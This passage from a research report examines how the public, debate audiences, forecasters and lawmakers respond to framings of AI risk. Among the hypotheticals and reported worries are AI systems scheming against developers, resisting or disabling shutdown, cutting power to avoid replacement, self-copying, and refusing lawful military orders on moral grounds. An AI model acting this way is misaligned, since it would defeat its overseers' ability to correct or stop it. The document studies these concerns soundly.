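Campaigners who work on biased software or job losses sometimes fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from those problems. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. Participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

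This outcome differs from that of the Seismic test, which makes people choose between messages. Each time someone picks a jobs message as the most compelling, they can't pick an extinction message, though in ordinary life they can worry about both. A speaker can therefore mention several causes of harm in one talk without expecting one to cancel another, which is roughly what Engagious recommends.

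The experiments don't settle whether the same is true of politicians, who have time for only so many hearings and laws. They also tested catastrophe as a whole, so the average would hide differences among people who deny that AI has goals. Some could become more worried after reading headlines about catastrophe because they imagine terrorists, while others could dismiss the headlines as science fiction.

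### Telling people that AI is not conscious

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues, came closer than anyone else to testing a belief about machine minds. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it tried out descriptions of AI on 8,255 people. Of these, 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The rest answered a pilot survey or joined interviews and focus groups, which ended in August 2024.

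The FrameWorks Institute recommends describing AI as software that searches huge data sets for patterns, and then adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are." Some people in the interviews and focus groups had argued that AI thinks on its own and could one day take over. The institute reports that a statement like the recommended one seemed to reassure them. They stopped discussing a takeover and began discussing how people should control a tool.

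Within minutes, these participants made the same inference as Andreessen. The institute counts this as a success because it considers the fear of a takeover a misconception that keeps people from noticing biased software. Russell would presumably reply that consciousness has nothing to do with the danger, so the participants were reassured by an irrelevant fact.

Either way, the finding is a problem for a speaker using the agency framing. Telling a doubtful audience that the machine feels nothing might keep some of them listening, but it might also calm the people who were already worried. The speaker could try to prevent this by immediately explaining what a program without feelings can still do, but the institute didn't test that combination.

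The evidence for the calming effect is thin. It comes from 100 short interviews and six focus groups with six people in each, and the institute doesn't say how many people changed their minds. The statement also combines the idea that the program only finds patterns in data with the idea that it isn't conscious. The first idea may have reassured people more than the second, because a program that only finds patterns sounds rather feeble.

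The first survey experiment could have separated the two. One group read only that AI finds patterns in data. Another read the same sentence with an added clause saying that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do." The survey then asked about support for eight policies, including strict limits on the data that companies can use. Comparing the two groups would show whether denying consciousness lowers support for regulation, which is close to this report's question. But the four graphs of results in the methods supplement cover other texts and outcomes, so they don't show this comparison.

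One of those graphs provides some evidence, because the texts behind it deny that AI is conscious and then describe harm. In the third experiment, two groups read that AI has no human awareness and that people are deeply involved in making and using it. One group's text added that AI echoes the biases of society, and the other's that it echoes the interests of powerful people. According to the FrameWorks Institute, the text about bias raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 percent compared with people who read nothing, which was not statistically significant. The text about power raised it by 6.5 percent, which was significant.

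People can evidently read that AI has no consciousness and still come away seeing more harm in it, provided the text gives the harm a human source. The two texts also differ in roughly the way that the accident and institutional framings do. The first describes a harm that a biased society passes on without meaning to, and the second adds that some people have too much control. (Both call the harm unintentional, so the contrast isn't sharp.)

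The 6.5 percent result is encouraging for the institutional framing, but the evidence is limited. The institute compared each text's readers with the group that read nothing, and did not report a test of one text against the other. Only about 225 people read each text. Across the three experiments, the institute tried 32 texts on several outcomes, so a few results would have reached significance by chance. The outcome concerned bias, which is very different from a power cut or a catastrophe. The last survey ended only four months after ChatGPT came out.

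Participants in the focus groups worried about AI for a different reason, its lack of feelings. They discussed software that helps decide where police patrol, who gets extra medical care and which children might end up in foster care. They said that solving such problems takes empathy and experience of human emotion, so they wanted to limit what AI is allowed to decide. This argument is stronger for people who are more certain that software feels nothing, but it supports keeping AI out of family courts more than it supports testing an off switch.

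The FrameWorks Institute's earlier interviews also point to a weakness in the misuse framing. Many people see AI as an objective tool, so when something goes wrong they blame whoever was using it. The institute says this leads them to focus on controlling individual "bad actors" and to underestimate the need to regulate the industry. People who think of AI as a mere tool may therefore readily accept a misuse story and still see no reason to inspect the company that made the tool. The institute recommends saying plainly that powerful companies control AI and benefit from it.

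It also admits a drawback to its advice. Telling people that AI isn't conscious might strengthen their belief that AI, lacking human failings, is objective and free of error. That would undermine the accident framing, which depends on people believing that software makes serious mistakes.

### Comparing the results

The table arranges the main results by framing where a study allows it, and otherwise by the harm described.

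| Framing or harm | Study | Outcome measured | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: dangerous new agents | AI Impacts | Change in estimated chance of catastrophe | About 500 Americans | Behind human processes |
| Mixed: human processes out of hand | AI Impacts | Same | Same | Largest increases |
| Probably misuse: weapons of mass destruction | Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | 1,063 Americans | Third of six themes |
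| Roughly accident: AI echoes social bias | FrameWorks Institute | Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm | 3,379 Americans in 15 groups | +1.75%, not significant |
| Roughly institutional: AI echoes the powerful | FrameWorks Institute | Same | Same | +6.5% |
| Extinction | Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | 1,063 Americans | Last of six themes |
| Extinction | Social Change Lab | Index of willingness to act | 3,467 British adults | 14 out of 100, the lowest |
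| Catastrophe | Hoes and Gilardi | Concern about catastrophe and about present harms | 10,800 people in the US and Britain | First rose, second did not fall |
| Jobs | Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | 1,063 Americans | First of six themes |
| Jobs | Social Change Lab | Index of willingness to act | 3,467 British adults | 58 out of 100 |
| Children | Trippenbach and colleagues | Most and least compelling message | 1,063 Americans | Second of six themes |
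| Environment | Social Change Lab | Index of willingness to act | 3,467 British adults | 100 out of 100 |

Messages about extinction increase concern, yet they come last in two large tests. These results are compatible because a message can change many people's minds and still be less popular than others. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 already worry about jobs and 20 about extinction. A jobs message persuades nobody new, while an extinction message persuades five people. The jobs message would probably still win a MaxDiff test, because 60 people agreed with it before they read it, but the extinction message would do better in a test that measured changes in belief.

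Which result matters depends on the speaker's goal. Someone organising a petition next month needs people who already care and will sign, while someone trying to convince a person who thinks AI is harmless needs to know which message changes beliefs. Only AI Impacts compared several arguments by how they changed beliefs.

A second source of confusion is that "existential risk" can have any of the four causes. For example, a sect could wipe out humanity with a virus designed using AI, even if no machine had goals. The low scores for extinction are therefore a reason for caution about stressing extreme outcomes in general, and a misuse story in which everyone dies might score just as badly.

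Messages about jobs and children don't belong to any of the four framings, because they identify who gets hurt. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself, one speaker could describe a fault that nobody intended, and another could describe a company that ignored its own warnings. Job losses are harder to fit into the framings, since a company can lawfully lay people off using software that works perfectly. So a test in which these messages do better than messages about extinction doesn't show that one framing works better than another.

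Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns about everyday harms could still lead to protection against catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, might produce laws requiring tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. They concede that such a campaign could achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. Even if it achieved more, campaigners who had never mentioned other dangers might struggle to explain why the audits should look for them.

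The message about jobs came first in the Seismic test but did only moderately well in Social Change Lab's. The two tests used different wording in different countries, but the focus groups suggest a further reason for the gap. People who see retraining as their own responsibility can find a message about jobs very compelling yet be unable to think of a petition that would help.

### No separate results for people who deny machine minds

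None of these studies reported whether people who deny machine minds responded differently from everyone else. The Seismic test broke its results down by age, sex, vote and whether people had children. The AI Impacts survey didn't ask about machine minds, though the wording of its arguments might have interested a firm denier a great deal. Its groups of 45 would also have been too small to divide.

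The FrameWorks Institute did ask people about machine minds, using survey statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI can feel emotions just like humans." But it treated these statements as misconceptions that a good text should reduce, so people responded to them after reading. Dividing readers by their responses would therefore mix people who had always denied that AI is conscious with people the text had just persuaded.

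The roughly 670 people across the three experiments who read nothing don't have this problem, and there are enough of them to detect a correlation as small as 0.08. The institute could check whether those who denied that AI can feel or become conscious were less supportive of regulation, though it changed some of the policy questions between surveys. That would show what deniers already think, but not what persuades them. In its pilot survey, the institute asked 250 people about machine minds before they read anything, which is the right order, but it didn't then ask them whether AI is dangerous.

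## How the arguments fared in debates, legislatures and churches

People who read a message in an experiment seldom hear anyone argue against it. Debates are closer to real life, because a listener who thinks machines can't want anything may hear an expert on stage agree. If the organisers poll the audience before and after, the votes give a rough idea of which side persuaded more people.

### A vote in Toronto

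The best-known vote on AI risk took place on June 22, 2023, on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's AI methods, spoke in favour. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the resolution, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The opponents won under the event's rules, although 64 percent of voters still agreed with the resolution afterwards.

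The shift may not be real. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), Karl von Wendt reports that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. It is unclear how many people replied. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 agreeing and 330 disagreeing, and none of them changed their minds. If 50 percent of those who agreed and 57 percent of those who disagreed answered the email, the result would still move from 67–33 to 64–36.

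The vote totals also can't show how many people changed their minds. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) says that only 3 percent did, but that is the net change. The totals would be the same if 20 percent of the audience had switched to "no" and 17 percent had switched to "yes".

Bengio and Tegmark said that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In von Wendt's paraphrase, LeCun said that people would make AI docile and that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to dominate, while Mitchell said that AI has no will of its own. Only Mitchell's answer denies that machines want things. LeCun's is a prediction about what engineers will build, and someone could accept it while believing that machines have goals. LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side, so the vote can't show which answer the audience preferred.

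Von Wendt admits to being "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark, so the paraphrases should be treated with some caution. If the paraphrases are roughly right, changing the framing would not have persuaded the opponents. Mitchell also said that AI would not make existing threats from malicious people much worse, and LeCun expected the good guys to have better AI. Mitchell expected AI to remain less capable than people for a long time, which is a reason to doubt all four accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

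One person who commented on von Wendt's article thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but still moved towards Bengio's view, because the other side "only made points I already knew and agreed with." This may happen often, since a listener who already believes that machines want nothing learns little from hearing it again and can be moved only by the side that tells them something new. The Toronto audience as a whole did not move towards Bengio's view, though.

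The Harvard book talk seemed to move its listeners much more. But a book talk, unlike a debate, has no opposing team, and both audiences had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Neither event's organizers recorded what listeners believed about machine minds.

### Two months of argument among forecasters

A longer argument might change more minds than a single evening's debate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were experts in AI and related subjects. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

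Neither group changed its forecast much. At the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 percent. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

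The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement can't be due to a lack of information or exposure to other views, since the participants had plenty of both. That seems right for these 22 people, who could summarise each other's arguments well. It is less clear for ordinary listeners, who may never have heard the argument about the off switch.

One of the main disagreements was over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The groups also differed on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything relevant, whether killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

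An invented calculation shows why settling the question of goals might not be enough. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20 percent chance that AI far surpasses people by 2100, a 20 percent chance that it then develops such goals, a 20 percent chance that it is able to kill everyone, and a 15 percent chance that society fails to stop it:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

If a speaker convinced this sceptic that dangerous goals were certain, the total would rise fivefold to 0.6 percent, still only about a thirtieth of the concerned group's estimate.

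The sceptics' median estimate was a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. But they expected AI to take much longer to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

The groups' forecasts were closest when they considered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result. Someone who gives a tiny probability of catastrophe this century may still think AI could do serious harm later, so a speaker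 could ask them about timing before arguing about minds.

This evidence is about risk sceptics, and the project did not separate out those who thought AI would have no goals. A sceptic who doubts that AI will often develop goals leading to extinction may still think it will have goals of some kind. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study as Rosenberg's (2025) *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle that referred to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

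### Briefing lawmakers

Campaigners report much more success with politicians. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, briefs lawmakers individually and asks them to sign a statement. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes that a third of the British politicians the group had met by May 2025 agreed to support its campaign. A year later, 125 had signed. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the success rate at about half among politicians who did not support the campaign before the meeting.

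These accounts come from people who want the campaign to succeed. García Martínez works for ControlAI, and lgonza belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, which lgonza declares as a conflict of interest in the article. The number of signatures is easier to trust than the explanation for it, because the signatures are public.

The statement notes that prominent scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation. A lawmaker who is sure that machines have no goals could still sign it out of concern that a hostile government might build superintelligence first.

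According to García Martínez, some people assume that a system has to be "conscious or evil" to scheme. García Martínez recommends replying that a system can work out that its developer's intended strategy isn't the one that best serves its long-term goals. This should help with a listener who denies only that machines have feelings, but someone who denies that machines have goals will object to the word "goals". García Martínez suggests clearing up the misconception before making the main point, but doesn't report how many lawmakers held it or how many changed their minds. The FrameWorks Institute's interviews suggest that clearing it up could also reassure people who had been worried.

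Others in legislatures doubted the danger for reasons unrelated to whether machines have minds. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that the recipes weren't very good. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop the company from building anything too dangerous.

García Martínez (2026) recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that many of those briefed were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. ControlAI explains this with the slogan that AI is "grown, not built." The slogan is a good answer to the person who told Rethink Priorities that AI will only do as programmed, because it describes how engineers make the software without crediting the result with a mind. It shows only that the makers may not know what the software will do, not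 that the software will do anything dangerous.

ControlAI's approach also conflicts with the results of some of the message tests. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of the statement warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez still opens with the scientists and executives who have warned of extinction, and lets politicians read the list of names. Similar warnings from company leaders did badly with conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, and expert opinion was the least effective argument in the AI Impacts survey.

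Politicians may respond differently because they have to defend their positions in public, and a list of Nobel laureates helps them do that. A 45-minute conversation also leaves time to answer objections. One objection is that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez reports answering it by pointing to scientists who have no such interest and to employees who gave up company shares to speak out.

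But the briefings had no control group, and lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Colleagues' signatures also mattered. García Martínez says that signing up new supporters became easier after the first 40 or 50, partly because existing supporters introduced others. So the rise from one in three to one in two may be due more to trusted colleagues than to better arguments.

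Some of the signatories have since backed a proposal that would apply to a disaster with any of the four causes. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. They defined an emergency by its likely effects, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. A big enough blackout would qualify whether it was caused by a gang, a frozen sensor or a program preventing its own shutdown. The House of Commons had not considered the proposal when lgonza wrote in May.

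The group also works abroad. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, as well as staff in more than 90 US congressional offices.

American lawmakers name a wide range of AI dangers when they choose the subject themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Min, describes an April 2026 roundtable where members of a House subcommittee took turns sharing their worries. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a Republican, asked about pornographic images that use someone's likeness. John McGuire, also a Republican, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because of its conclusions about "moral" behaviour.

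McGuire worries that a machine might refuse an order, while people who fear an AI-assisted coup worry that it would never refuse one. A colleague who is certain that software has no morals could still share McGuire's concern and regard a refusal as a malfunction.

### What voters hear in "loss of control"

Campaigners who warn that people could lose control of AI usually mean that a system might act against its operators and resist correction, but voters may understand the warning differently.

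*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a volunteer's account of about five shifts canvassing in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who favours AI safety laws. The canvasser told voters that "we could lose control over" AI, and that the companies don't know how their own systems work and are in an arms race. About 90 percent of the voters stayed for the whole conversation. Based on the year before, the canvasser had expected to hear that AI is just "a word predictor" or a financial bubble.

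A commenter on the account was unconvinced, arguing that most hostility to AI is about companies, governments and employers using it in ways that ordinary people have no say in. The commenter said that this is what "loss of control" means to ordinary people, and that an AI takeover is so strange an idea that most would associate it only with films. Another commenter disagreed, reporting that ordinary people mostly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world, though they take the question about jobs more seriously.

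Under the commenter's interpretation, a voter who agrees that "we could lose control" is agreeing with the institutional framing, which would explain why the phrase persuades people who think of AI as a word predictor. The canvasser was happy with that, reasoning that political allies who want the same laws don't have to agree on how likely the worst outcome is. That works as long as the laws deal with both problems, but a rule that gives workers a say in how employers use AI would address only the institutional meaning of "control".

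The canvasser also judged which conversations had been persuasive, and the district had many college-educated voters. People are often polite to canvassers. A national poll of registered voters that Jain describes suggests that agreeing with a canvasser may have little effect on how people vote. Nearly all of those who thought human extinction from AI was likely left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent of voters both thought it likely and ranked AI that high.

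The word "control" also caused confusion in *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, a survey for which an interviewer and two friends questioned 101 people face to face on doorsteps and streets in New York and New Jersey. One question originally mentioned "controls on developing more powerful AI", and at least one person took it to mean politicians getting control of the AI systems. The interviewer changed the word to "limits", but people still misunderstood the question. Some said they hated AI and then answered that they would be less likely to vote for a politician who wanted to limit it.

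Almost everyone in the survey worried that superhuman AI could become too powerful for people to control. Of the 96 people with an opinion on whether companies should develop it, only two wanted them to go ahead under current rules or as fast as possible. The interviewer got the impression that many people who were excited about AI didn't believe superhuman AI was possible, but disliked the idea when asked to imagine it. A couple of others refused to answer because they considered superhuman AI impossible.

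As in the Corion experiments, people may have accepted the premise only while answering the question. The interviewer also notes several sources of bias, including having to guess which answer best matched what a rambling respondent had said.

### The Vatican

Canvassers and pollsters rarely know whether the person they are speaking to denies that machines have minds, but some institutions have put that denial in writing.

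In January 2025, two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. They accept that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but deny that it can think. In their view, human understanding involves a body, relationships with others and an openness to truth, which computing power cannot supply. They also hold that only human beings can be moral agents, so responsibility for what AI does stays with the people who design, sell and use it.

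The Vatican offices still take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. They call weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention a grave ethical concern, and warn that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They mention researchers' fears that such technology could act in ways that threaten entire regions or even humanity, and say this danger demands serious attention.

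The warning fits more than one framing. It concerns war, in which people use AI to kill, but a weapon that acts in ways its makers did not intend could fit an accident story or an agency story. Elsewhere in the note, the offices object to the concentration of power over AI in a few companies, which is an institutional concern. Nothing in the note depends on machines having wants or feelings.

Denying that machines have minds even strengthens the Vatican's case for limits. The Vatican argues that because a machine has no moral judgment, nobody should let it decide who lives and who dies. People in the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups reasoned the same way about child welfare and medical care. The argument supports keeping a person in charge of a weapon, though a person can be formally in charge of a weapon without being able to stop it.

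Pope Francis had already offered a way to describe machine behaviour without implying a mind. In June 2024 he told G7 leaders that a machine can make a technical choice among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistics, but that only human beings can decide in their hearts. In these terms, the parcel-routing program could "choose" to disable its off switch without deciding anything. A speaker addressing a Catholic audience might do better to say that a machine "chooses" than that it "wants", although nobody seems to have tested this.

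His successor, Leo XIV, has emphasised work more. Shortly after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

The Vatican's example shows that people can firmly deny that machines think and still regard a catastrophe involving AI as a serious possibility. It doesn't show that an argument about AI risk persuaded the Vatican of anything. The Vatican's view of the human mind is centuries older than computers, and its concern about autonomous weapons continues earlier teaching on war and weapons of mass destruction. An official text is a poor guide to what believers think. One religious person in the New York survey said that if God wills it, AI should have more control.

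### State bills that declare AI non-sentient

A similar religious idea lies behind Ohio's House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative, introduced in September 2025. The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all legal purposes". According to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an AI system could not be a legal person, marry, manage a company or own property under the bill. The law also could not treat it as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The bill covers present systems and any future "artificial superintelligence".

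Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that Claggett told reporters he wanted to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". He bases the distinction on the belief that human beings are made in the image of God, and says that a donkey able to speak would still not be a human. He thus denies that any machine could ever be sentient, but this leaves open whether a machine could pursue a goal.

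His practical aim is to stop people from blaming the software. He says courts must hold that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind." The bill would therefore make the users or owners of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. A developer or manufacturer could also be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but not just because somebody misused the product.

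The blackout example shows that the machine's inner life would matter little in court. The table gives a likely reading of the bill as Claggett introduced it.

| Cause of the blackout | Who could be liable under House Bill 469 |
|---|---|
| The system cut the power to prevent its replacement | The utility, and the vendor if a design defect was to blame |
| A gang told it to open the breakers | The gang, and the utility if it neglected oversight |
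| A faulty reading set off two utilities' systems | The utilities, and any vendor whose design was defective |
| The vendor ignored its own cold-weather tests | The utility, and the vendor if those tests had revealed a defect |

A court would reach almost the same result whether the harm was described as the system's own act or as an accident. The judge would ask who owned the system, whether they supervised it properly and whether its design was defective, and would not have to rule on whether it had goals.

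Besides covering who pays for damage, the bill would require developers, manufacturers and owners to prioritize safety mechanisms, which might include regular evaluations. Owners or developers would also have to report incidents that cause serious injury, death or major property damage. Under another clause, labelling a system "aligned," "ethically trained," or "value locked" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. A system may not behave as its maker advertises, and a lawmaker can see the need for that clause without thinking that the system feels anything.

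Under the bill, a parent company could also be liable if it deliberately kept an AI subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages, but this would not help if the parent company also lacked the money.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because it would stop companies from blaming an "AI agent" for harm. TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed it, saying that existing law already covers defective design and that the new liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who took neither side, noted that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include spellcheck.

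Scott also wanted the bill to say "consciousness" instead of "sentience", arguing that animals are sentient but nobody considers them rational decision makers. To Scott, consciousness suggests autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. The change would make the bill's denial much broader. A legislature that declared AI incapable of autonomy would be making a claim about what machines can do, and the Hugging Face attack would be hard to reconcile with that claim.

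The bill seems unlikely to become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 but no vote, even though Claggett chairs the committee (Pluribus News, *States want to clarify*, 2025). In November 2026, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported that the state still had no substantial AI rules and would probably not pass any before the December deadline. Bills not passed by the end of the two-year session lapse.

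Claggett is certain that machines don't have minds, but he still wants states to be able to regulate AI. When Republicans in Congress considered blocking state AI laws in November 2025, he was among the Ohio lawmakers who objected, according to State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025). But he seems to have started from a belief about human beings and responsibility, so his case, like the Vatican's, is no evidence that a warning about AI persuaded him.

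Other states have proposed similar measures. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban* describes Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", House Bill 1462, which would also have declared AI non-sentient and barred it from owning property or running a company. It did not pass. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Kentucky Democrat Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. The state's next regular legislative session begins in January 2027.

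A law can deny AI legal personhood without denying that it has a mind. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain. Since 2022, Idaho law has denied personhood to both AI and animals, and animals plainly do feel pain. A legislator who believes that chatbots have feelings could still vote for Camuel's bill, but the Ohio and Missouri bills would state in law that AI is not sentient.
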